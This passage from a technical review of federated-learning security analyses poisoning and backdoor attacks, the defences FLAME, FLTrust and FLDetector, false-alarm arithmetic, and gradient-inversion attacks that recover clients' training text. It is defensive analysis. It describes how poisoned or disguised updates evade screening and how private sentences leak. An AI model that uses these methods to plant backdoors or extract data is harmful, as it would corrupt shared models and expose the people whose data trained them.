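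With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets at these shares of malicious clients, and mostly did so even when the share was 1%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple, low-overhead defences are enough, and they questioned the need for more demanding ones.

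They also found that limiting how many examples each client may train on is an even simpler defence against data poisoning. Their strongest data poisoners used 20,000 to 50,000 bad examples per device, about a thousand times what an honest client held. The limit works because a data poisoner still runs the genuine app, which can enforce it, whereas a model poisoner would ignore it.

### What the low losses depend on

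The result for the plain mean is less reassuring than the table suggests, because the paper measures damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. A model poisoner can multiply its update by an enormous number, so the first poisoner that the coordinator samples ruins an undefended model and stops it from learning. If that happens in round 300, the reported accuracy is still the best from the first 299 rounds.

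In the FEMNIST simulation, each round used 50 of the 34,000 clients. At a share of 0.01%, three or four clients are malicious, and one of them is selected in about 0.5% of rounds, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of training. If the coordinator noticed the collapse and went back to an earlier model, the loss would be limited to what the table shows, but releasing the final model could mean losing nearly all of the model's accuracy.

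Real rounds are also much larger. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives a range that goes up to 5,000 phones per round. At that size, if the same 0.01% of phones were model poisoners, about 39% of rounds would include one, and the plain mean would probably fail within the first few rounds. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, model poisoning of the plain mean already got worse as they sampled more clients per round. Norm clipping avoids this problem because one clipped update among 5,000 contributes at most a five-thousandth of the clipping limit to the average. Their paper is therefore good evidence for norm clipping on large fleets, but it gives little support for going without a defence.

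The percentages also don't transfer to smaller systems, because an attacker pays per device. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and break into costs about $25. For Gboard, 0.01% of installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million before engineering costs. For an app with 10,000 users, 100 phones would cost $2,500 and make up about 1% of the clients, a hundred times the supposedly realistic share. Engineering costs don't shrink in the same way, and they may protect a small app better than the cost of phones does.

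### Fake clients

If the coordinator accepts any software that implements its protocol, an attacker may not need phones, because one computer can pose as thousands of clients. PoisonedFL and the earlier MPAF attack both work this way.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems are adequately protected against fake accounts, and argue that a company facing millions of them should fix its security checks before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but it means their result depends on those checks. On Android, the relevant check is attestation, in which the device proves to a server that it is genuine and unmodified. Without something similar, nothing keeps the attacker's share of clients near 0.01%. In an open federation with 1,000 honest clients, an attacker needs only 200 fake ones to reach the one-sixth share in the PoisonedFL experiments.

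Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. A consortium is better protected against them because its members know one another, although fake customers or patients could still feed bad data to an honest member.

### How researchers test defences

If experts had misjudged the attackers, they might have misjudged the defences too. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences. Their follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), identifies six common weaknesses and counts how often they occur:

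| Weakness in the experiments | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Tested only on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits | About 30% |
| Gave clients similar data | About 50% |
| Used FedSGD, which takes one training step per round and learns slowly | About 40% |
| Used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
| Did not test a cross-device system | 76% |
| Did not report accuracy for individual clients | 96% |

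These weaknesses bias the results in different directions. Easy data, similar clients and simple attacks make a defence look better than it is. Slow training makes attacks look more damaging, because the attacker has more rounds to act. Leaving out cross-device systems also tends to exaggerate the danger. When Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users in each round, the attack had no effect even on the plain mean. That run also used small rounds, so it doesn't show what would happen with thousands of phones per round.

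Accuracy for individual clients matters because average accuracy can be high even when a defence ignores unusual but honest clients, like the fifth hospital in the earlier example.

The broadest comparison of defences is *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR10. It used both similar and uneven client data, and trained models with both FedSGD and a method that makes several local passes per round. Every client took part in every round, so the attackers never had to wait for the coordinator to sample them.

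The next table averages the results over these settings. Eight of the attacks try to ruin the model, and for these the table gives the accuracy that remained. The other seven try to cause particular errors, mostly through backdoors, and for these it gives their success rate. FLAME and FLTrust are screening methods, and FLTrust needs the coordinator to hold a small clean dataset.

| Defence | Accuracy left, MNIST | Accuracy left, CIFAR10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR10 |
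|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR10. Norm clipping recovered about half of the accuracy lost on MNIST and more than half on CIFAR10, but it did almost nothing to stop targeted attacks. This is consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that simple defences suffice, which covered only untargeted attacks, but a company would be wrong to apply that conclusion to backdoors. On MNIST, Multi-Krum blocked many targeted attacks but left the model less accurate than the plain mean did under untargeted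 ones.

Attacks did more damage when the data was uneven. Under untargeted attacks on such data, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next best defences, including norm clipping, averaged around 66%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. When they raised the attackers' share on MNIST from 10% to 48%, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLTrust's by about 1%.

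The benchmark has some of the weaknesses that Khan and colleagues list, because half of its runs used MNIST and half used FedSGD. It also provides little evidence about federated learning on phones, because it used full participation and large shares of attackers. It is more relevant to a consortium, whose members take part in every round.

### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backdoors survive conditions closer to those of a phone fleet. Its test framework, TFLlib, simulated 100 clients and sampled ten at random for each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. These clients could take part only when sampled and could not see honest clients' updates.

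Each attack ran in two settings. In the ideal setting, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data were uneven, slower devices did less training and some updates failed to arrive. Only FEMNIST had the same data split in both settings, its natural division by writer. The coordinator used FedAvg with no defence. Training lasted 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on text and tables.

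Most earlier studies had reported a backdoor's success in the last round alone. Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last 10% of rounds:

BSA = (sum of the success rates in those rounds) / (number of those rounds)

Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time in the last round but only 30% in each of the nine rounds before it. The old measure gives 90%, while BSA, the average over those ten rounds, gives 36%. A second measure, BSV, describes how much the success rate varies around that average. The paper calls BSV a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. The paper also tracks the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs over the same rounds, because a backdoor that visibly damages the model is easier to notice.

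In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. The practical setting produced a more mixed picture, which Chen and colleagues present in charts without a table of values:

| Dataset | Backdoors in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | Several attacks still succeeded often, but some varied a lot between rounds |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Success varied a lot between rounds |
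| IMDB (film reviews) | Several attacks still succeeded often, and the stronger ones did little damage to ordinary accuracy |
| AGNews (news articles) | Same pattern as IMDB |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | Edge-case backdoors worked consistently; the other three attacks did much worse |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | One attack succeeded often at a single share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that point; model replacement mostly failed |

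Edge-case backdoors use inputs that rarely appear in honest clients' data, so honest training does little to correct them. Model replacement scales up a malicious update until it dominates the average of client updates. On several datasets, adding more attackers did not reliably make a backdoor stronger.

Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimate the risk. That seems right for the tabular datasets, but the text results are concerning because some backdoors stayed both effective and hard to notice, and language models on phones are the main production use of federated learning.

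The study tested no defences, so it can't show whether norm clipping would have stopped the backdoors that survived. TFLlib includes untargeted attacks and measures the accuracy lost to them over the last 10% of rounds, which would avoid the best-round problem in the 2022 paper, but Chen and colleagues left out those results as incomplete. The practical setting changes data, devices and connections together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The study covers only cross-device training, but its 100 clients are far fewer than a phone fleet would have, and its shares of attackers are 10 to 1,000 times those that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

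### How often attackers get into a round

Some attacks assume that four of the ten clients in a round are malicious. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if clients are sampled randomly, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. That is correct if each of the ten places is an independent draw. If the coordinator never picks the same client twice in a round, the number falls only slightly, to 69.

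However, an attacker doesn't need four places in almost every round. Krum can tolerate at most three attackers in a round of ten clients. With ten compromised clients, four or more land in the same round about 0.8% of the time, or roughly four times in 500 rounds.

Their other calculation is misleading. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times. This is the chance that one particular client gets into five particular rounds. An attacker with ten compromised clients only needs one of them to be there each time. The chance of that is

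1 − C(90, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.67

for a single round, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. For five rounds running it is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, the attacker could expect about 22 separate streaks of five rounds or more. Random sampling still makes a lone attacker weak, since one compromised client would get into only about 50 of the 500 rounds. It does much less against an attacker who holds a tenth of the clients.

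### One bad member in ten

A consortium does not randomly sample its members, so a malicious member takes part in every round. If one of ten members is malicious, it makes up 10% of the federation, a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning. It can also push the global model in the same direction each round, which is what makes PoisonedFL effective.

Better aggregation can't eliminate the difference. The lower bound in *Fixing by Mixing* implies that with one attacker among 5,000 phones, even the best aggregation rule can't guarantee an error below about 1.4% of the honest clients' standard deviation. With one attacker among ten consortium members, the limit is 35%, and the standard deviation itself is often larger because the members differ more from one another.

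The reassuring experiments hardly cover this situation. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in a simulated consortium of 50 organisations, where a small percentage of the organisations' users supplied bad data. The poisoning had no effect, even when updates were combined with a plain mean. But if all the bad users belong to one organisation, that organisation is only 2% of the federation. They did not test model poisoning by a member because they considered it impractical.

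There are good reasons to think poisoning is less likely in a consortium of banks or hospitals than in a phone fleet. Members sign contracts, and a dishonest one would risk a lawsuit and possibly prosecution. Professionals maintain the members' systems, and an outsider would have to break in and stay there throughout training, which is harder than stealing a file and leaving. Everyone in a consortium also knows who sent which update, unless cryptography hides it, whereas an attacker in a phone fleet is anonymous.

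A contract deters only members who expect to be caught, which is a serious weakness if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. The other members may see that the model got worse without being able to tell who caused it. Contracts also do not prevent honest mistakes. A hospital that records a measurement in the wrong unit or mixes up two columns can send bad updates in every round. Robust aggregation was originally meant to handle malfunctions as well as attacks, and malfunctions may be the better reason for a consortium to use it.

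Some evidence also suggests that existing defences struggle at such shares. In a later dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), Shejwalkar tested model poisoning on cross-silo systems with 20% malicious clients, or two members in ten. Attacks tailored to the aggregation rule did significantly more damage than earlier attacks by Fang and colleagues, and the dissertation describes previous defences as "brittle" against strong attackers. It still concludes that such attackers have little relevance in practice. For consortia, that conclusion rests on the argument about contracts, since the experimental results count against it.

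### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

All of these estimates come from simulations and reasoning about costs, not from recorded attacks on deployed systems. Records of real attacks would be a better guide, but a successful attack might go unrecorded.

An untargeted attack can reduce a model's accuracy by too little to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% with one. The company has no clean version to compare it with, so it may assume this is the best the model can do. They suggest that a competitor could profit from such a loss. A backdoor is even harder to find because it affects only inputs the attacker has chosen.

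A company that suspects poisoning may have no evidence to investigate. Even without secure aggregation, a coordinator may delete the individual updates after averaging them, which protects privacy but destroys the evidence. The absence of an incident report is informative only if the operator kept records that could have revealed an attack and had a reason to publish what it found.

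## Detecting and rejecting abnormal updates

Robust aggregation limits how far a bad update can move the model, but doesn't necessarily identify who sent the update. Update screening is meant to find bad updates so that the coordinator can reject them or give them less weight. In a consortium, it could also help members work out who damaged the model.

A screening system needs a measurement for each update, a threshold that separates normal from suspicious, a response to suspicious clients, and a way to readmit them. Three well-known methods, FLAME, FLTrust and FLDetector, make these choices differently.

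### FLAME: comparing the updates with one another

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed a defence against backdoors that uses only the current round's updates. In each round, the coordinator:

1. computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite;
2. looks for a cluster of similar updates that contains more than half of the clients, and rejects every update outside it;
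3. shrinks the remaining updates to at most the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones;
4. averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median length.

Some earlier filters always split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, even when nobody was attacking. FLAME can keep every client's update if they are all similar enough. However, it can reject almost half of the clients, because the cluster it keeps only has to contain a majority.

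Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no filter is guaranteed to catch every backdoor, since the attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update. FLAME's filter therefore targets the updates that deviate most, and added noise is supposed to remove any remaining backdoors. They prove that the noise works for linear models but rely on experiments for neural networks.

The specification is also ambiguous because the text describes angles between updates, while the algorithm computes angles between the clients' whole models. Suppose the shared model is (10, 0) and two clients have updates of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The updates point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, but the cosine distance between the resulting models, (10, 1) and (10, −1), is only about 0.02. The clustering algorithm adapts to the scale of the distances, which reduces the problem, but two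 programmers could still build different filters from the same paper.

Like Krum, FLAME compares every pair of updates, which is expensive in large rounds: 5,000 phones make about 12.5 million pairs.

### FLTrust: comparing updates with a trusted one

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the coordinator collects a small, clean "root" dataset and trains on it in every round, as a client would. The paper suggests that about 100 examples can be enough. For a keyboard app, employees could type them.

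The coordinator's own update, g₀, then serves as the reference. Each client's update gᵢ gets a trust score equal to the cosine of its angle to g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The coordinator rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

For example, suppose the reference is (1, 0) and four clients send (0.8, 0.6), (3, 4), (−10, 0) and (0, 2). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0. After rescaling, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is (0.71, 0.69). The last two updates have no effect, despite the large size of (−10, 0). However, (0, 2) might come from an honest client whose data include useful information that the root dataset doesn't cover.

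FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the coordinator's data provide the reference. Cao and colleagues report that even when 60% of clients colluded in an attack adapted to FLTrust, a digit recogniser had a 4% error, the same error as FedAvg without an attack.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. A drug company consortium could use public protein structures as its root dataset, but the assumption would not hold, since members joined because their own structures differ from the public ones. The guarantee also weakens as models grow, because a model with 100 times as many parameters needs roughly 100 times as many clean examples for a similar error bound.

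### FLDetector: comparing a client with its own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the observation that an honest client's updates change predictably as the shared model changes. FLDetector predicts client i's next update as

ĝᵢᵗ = gᵢᵗ⁻¹ + Ĥᵗ · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where gᵢᵗ⁻¹ is the client's previous update, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the latest change in the shared model, and Ĥᵗ estimates how fast updates change as the model moves. Updates here are gradients. In a one-parameter model, suppose the client last sent 1.0, the model has since moved by −0.5, and Ĥ is 0.4. The prediction is 0.8. An actual update of 0.85 misses it by 0.05, while −0.85 misses it by 1.65.

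The coordinator divides its prediction error for each client by the total error for all clients, then averages the result over the last ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score. If a statistical test finds that the scores form more than one group, the coordinator splits the clients into two groups and flags the one with the higher scores.

The original experiments with FLDetector were encouraging. On CIFAR10, with 28% of clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule, an untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%. With FLDetector, accuracy under the same attack was 65.9%. FLDetector also reduced the success rates of three backdoor attacks from more than 90% to less than 3%.

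All clients took part in every round of these experiments. That is realistic for a consortium, but a phone that trains only once has no previous update to compare with. The coordinator also has to keep each client's previous update instead of deleting it after averaging.

| | FLAME | FLTrust | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Angles between clients' updates | Angle to the coordinator's update | Prediction errors over ten rounds |
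| Threshold | Outside the majority cluster | 90° or more; smaller angles still reduce the weight | In the higher-scoring of two groups |
| Response | Drops the update | Gives the update no weight | Removes the client and restarts training |
| Return | Automatic in the next round | Automatic in the next round | No procedure |
| Main requirement | An honest majority | A clean, representative dataset | The same clients in successive rounds |

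### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a coordinator receives 1,000 updates, 10 of them malicious, and its filter flags 90% of malicious updates and 5% of honest ones. The filter would flag nine malicious updates and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged updates would be malicious.

With a malicious share m, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

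d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m))

The same filter therefore looks much better in an experiment with many attackers:

| Malicious share | Correct flags per 1,000 updates | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 50 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the share of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. At that share, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct.

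Wrongly flagging an honest client's update does little harm if the coordinator ignores it only for that round and all honest clients are equally likely to be flagged. Losing a random 5% of a thousand updates barely changes the average. The harm is greater when the coordinator ignores the same clients' updates every time.

### Which honest clients get excluded

False alarms fall mostly on clients with unusual data, as the limits on robust averaging would suggest. A hospital that treats rare diseases may fall outside FLAME's majority cluster, and FLTrust gives it no influence if its update is at right angles to the coordinator's. FLDetector compares each client with its own past but uses one estimate of Ĥ for everyone, so its prediction will be wrong for an honest client whose updates change differently from the average. Its proof that malicious clients get higher expected scores assumes that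 clients have similar data and covers only attackers who reverse their updates.

Later experiments support this concern. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023) compares its own method with FLDetector on CIFAR10. Under one attack, FLDetector's performance score was 0.52 with similar data across clients, 0.55 with moderately uneven data and 0.02 with very uneven data. The other method's score fell only from 0.63 to 0.58. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributes this to differences between clients' data.

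A keyboard model that screens out speakers of a minority dialect in this way will not learn the dialect.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several screening methods on five image datasets. They used 100 to 400 clients, made 30% of them malicious, and had every client take part in every round. They also ran each method without attackers.

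The paper's headings for false alarms and missed attackers appear to be swapped. For example, FLAME's results for one attack on CIFAR10 list a false-alarm rate of 9%, a miss rate of 28% and an overall accuracy of 78%. With 30% of clients malicious, those rates would give an accuracy of 85%, but swapping them gives 78%. The table below swaps the headings back and shows the range across the five datasets under an attack that adapts to the defence.

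| Method | Honest clients flagged, no attack | Malicious clients caught, adaptive attack | Honest clients flagged, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 35–44% | 66–82% | 18–33% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% | 53–75% | 16–30% |
| FLDetector | 32–48% | 67–84% | 13–22% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0–2% | 97–100% | 4–9% |

The first column matters most for a phone fleet, where most rounds probably contain few attackers or none. FLAME and FLDetector each flagged at least a third of honest clients in almost every case, far more than the 5% in the worked example. On CIFAR10 without attackers, the final model was 72% accurate with FLAME and 77% with FLDetector, compared with 84% for the best method. The noise FLAME adds may explain some of its lower accuracy.

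Dou and colleagues' own method, SafeFL-CL, performed best. The coordinator records the shared model over the first 25 to 30 rounds, then creates 100 artificial examples that would train a model along a similar path. It tests each client's model on these examples and keeps the largest group of clients with similar errors. The coordinator doesn't need a clean dataset, but it has to use a simpler clustering filter during those first rounds.

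SafeFL-CL's results need independent confirmation, because the figures for its sister method, SafeFL-ML, are inconsistent with how that method flags clients. SafeFL-ML flags every client whose error is above the median, so without attackers it should clear about half of the clients in each round, but the paper reports 92% to 99%.

An undetected attacker doesn't always do damage. In one backdoor test on handwriting, FLTrust failed to detect 60% of the malicious clients, but the backdoor worked only 4% of the time. FLTrust had also limited the length of those clients' updates.

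### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested screening against attackers who disguise their updates. They took four known attacks and added a technique that makes the malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. They report the resulting model's error rate, not the share of attackers caught.

The table shows their results on CIFAR10 with data split unevenly among 30 clients, six of them malicious. Each cell gives the error rate under the original attack, then under the disguised version. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

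| Attack | FLAME | FLTrust | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| Reversed updates | 53% → 67% | 51% → 86% | 60% → 90% |
| Trim attack | 50% → 62% | 49% → 86% | 48% → 89% |
| Krum attack | 50% → 87% | 50% → 84% | 89% → 88% |
| Min-Max attack | 48% → 79% | 50% → 64% | 48% → 90% |

FLDetector stopped most of the original attacks, but under every disguised attack the resulting model was about as good as guessing. FLAME and FLTrust did somewhat better, though neither was reliable. Of the nine aggregation rules tested, only a filter called DnC kept the error below 60% against all four disguised attacks.

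A stricter threshold would not solve this. The disguised updates had about the same Multi-Krum distance scores as honest ones, and sometimes looked more normal. Any threshold that rejected them would also reject many honest clients. Guo and colleagues designed a defence with full knowledge of their attack, and it failed too.

Results were better in some other settings. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, FLTrust's error never exceeded 15% when only 10% of clients were malicious, compared with 10% to 12% without an attack. FLDetector's error reached 72% in the same tests. The CIFAR10 models were also weak to begin with, wrong about half the time without any attack. Even so, these experiments are strong evidence against relying on a filter alone.

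### What to do with a flagged client

In the original FLDetector procedure, the coordinator stops training as soon as it flags any client, removes the flagged clients and restarts. A robust aggregation rule then handles any attackers FLDetector missed. Screening begins at round 50 by default, so every false alarm wastes at least 50 rounds. In the worst FEMNIST case, Zhang and colleagues found that FLDetector wrongly flagged 20% of honest clients, which would permanently exclude about 43 of the 216.

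Dou and colleagues instead ignore a flagged client's update for that round only. They point out that attackers may attack in some rounds and behave normally in others, and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients. If a filter has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent from round to round, removing clients after one flag would exclude 92% of honest clients within 50 rounds.

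A consortium could suspend a member only after repeated flags, such as flags in at least five of the last ten rounds. If errors are independent, an honest member would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of suspension in any ten rounds, while an attacker whom the filter detects 90% of the time would almost always be suspended. But an honest hospital with unusual data might be flagged half the time, which would give it a 62% chance of suspension. Repeated flags are good evidence that a client differs from the others, but they don't prove that it is malicious.

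Suspension should therefore lead to an investigation. The coordinator could set aside the member's updates, tell the member why, and ask it to check its data for mistakes. It could readmit the member after a corrected update, or after other evidence showed that the unusual data were genuine. Checks on the data and the finished model can help to establish whether they are. In a phone fleet, the coordinator can't ask the phones' owners to investigate, so dropping the update for one round is usually the only sensible response.

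The coordinator can also look for malicious clients after an attack has succeeded. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the finished model got wrong and works back to the clients responsible. In all of the paper's experiments, FLForensics identified malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients. Tracing requires stored records from training and can begin only after somebody notices the wrong answer.

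All of these error rates come from simulations, so an operator can't use them to predict how many alerts to expect or how many would be real attacks. Those estimates would require operating records of thresholds, alerts, investigations and readmissions. Screening also requires access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

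## Secure aggregation and its conflict with inspecting updates

A coordinator that screens updates has to inspect each one, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, which protects clients' privacy but also prevents the coordinator from inspecting a malicious client's update.

### How an update reveals training data

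A client's update can reveal its training data. The simplest case is a network that starts with a fully connected layer, where each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a client trains on one example with the inputs (3, 5). The gradient for a neuron's weights is the input times an error signal, and the gradient for its bias is the error signal alone. If the error signal is 0.2, the client sends (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. The server can divide the first by the second to recover the private input, (3, 5).

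With two examples, their gradients are added together. If the second example is (1, 9) with an error signal of 0.3, the same division gives (1.8, 7.4), which matches neither example. But some neurons respond to only one example in a batch, and for those the division still recovers the example exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovers these isolated examples, subtracts their contribution and then looks for others that this has isolated. On image benchmarks, the attack recovered 94% to 100% of the examples in batches of up to 128. It needs a fully connected first layer and clients that send the gradient of a single training step. Most image models start with a different kind of layer, and FedAvg clients usually take many steps.

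For other networks, the attacker can use gradient matching. It starts with random noise x, computes the gradient that x would produce, and adjusts x to reduce the distance

D(∇L(x), ∇L(x\*))

where L is the training loss and ∇L(x\*) is the gradient the client sent for its private data x\*. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested this on images. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *Poisoning with A Pill*.) Recovery got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained models. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 network than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18. Under simplifying assumptions, they also proved an upper bound on the error, part of which grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels. Going from one image to 64 multiplies that part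 by eight.

Local steps also help protect the client's data, because the coordinator sees only the model before and after training, not the gradients in between. Guo and colleagues tested this protection on small photographs, scoring the attacker's reconstructions by their similarity to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The scores were 0.13 to 0.23 when the attacker treated the whole update as a single gradient, and 0.30 to 0.53 when it knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. A coordinator normally chooses those settings, so the higher scores are the relevant ones, which weakens Guo and colleagues' conclusion that FedAvg itself resists the attack. Extra training did not lower these scores. With batches of 16, the score was 0.51 after one pass over the data and 0.53 after five.

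*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), provides the most reassuring evidence. They gave an honest-but-curious coordinator very favourable conditions, with one image per update and known labels. Of five modern image models at normal resolution, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. Three object detectors yielded nothing when clients trained them in the usual way. Small design choices had large effects. For example, ResNet-18 was vulnerable or resistant depending on the order of operations inside its blocks.

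Most of these researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated learning software, but they strengthened the earlier attacks before concluding that the models resisted them. The study excludes dishonest coordinators and attackers who already have a good model of what the clients' images look like. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of data. They describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tables of patient records to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the pilot did not continue.

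### Recovering text from the combined update

For text, a much more worrying result appeared in November 2026. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences word for word. The attacker was another client, not the coordinator. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round, which gives it the average update, and subtracts its own contribution.
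2. It finds out which tokens (words or parts of words) the other clients used. In some models, only the input-layer rows for those tokens have a non-zero gradient.
3. It assembles likely sentences from the tokens and keeps those whose gradients fit the average.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has found, then searches what is left.

In the main test, the first pass found 51 of 128 sentences and later passes found another 49. The attack uses only the average, which every client can work out from the models it receives. Secure aggregation would therefore not prevent it, although the researchers did not test this.

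The headline figure depends heavily on the model and the amount of text:

| Test | Sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens | 100 (78%) |
| Pythia-160M, 512 film-review sentences of up to 8 tokens | 41–43% |
| Pythia-160M, 32 emails of up to 48 tokens | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, 32 film-review sentences | 7 (22%) |
| GPT-2, 2,208 sentences over twelve tests | 38 (2%) |

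Pythia's parallel layers suit the attack. GPT-2 and Mistral lack them, so Shrikanth and colleagues had to use a weaker version on those models. GPT-2 also uses the same parameters for reading and writing tokens, which makes it harder to tell which tokens the clients used. The paper describes this design as standard in small models that run on devices, so the GPT-2 result may be a better guide to keyboard models than the 80% figure. For Pythia, false matches became common with longer texts. At a limit of 96 tokens, only two thirds of the sentences the attacker accepted were correct.

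The paper's formulas assume that each client sends one gradient, but recovery stayed the same across 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. Clipping the gradients did not reduce recovery. Adding random noise reduced it to zero at every noise level tested, but that test covered only Pythia-160M and the film reviews, so it doesn't show that noise would protect other models or stop other attacks.

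These results are compatible with the failed attacks on images. Recovering images from updates is hard with modern models and an honest coordinator, but short texts can leak even from the average of several clients' updates. A hospital or bank therefore can't rely on the image results to decide whether a language model's updates need protection.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol on which Google based its first production system. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 2. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −34 becomes 66. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask: 30 for A and B, 55 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

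| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 + 55 | 89 |
| B | 7 | −30 + 81 | 58 |
| C | 2 | −55 − 81 | 66 |

The coordinator adds 89, 58 and 66 to get 213, which wraps around to 13, the correct sum. Each value looks random by itself. In practice, clients first convert their parameters to whole numbers, and every parameter needs its own mask. Two clients can agree on one short secret and each expand it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to exchange millions of masks.

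If C disconnects before sending anything, the coordinator has only 89 + 58, which wraps around to 47 instead of the correct 11. The excess of 36 comes from the masks that A and B shared with C (55 + 81 = 136, which wraps around to 36). To remove it, the coordinator needs C's secret.

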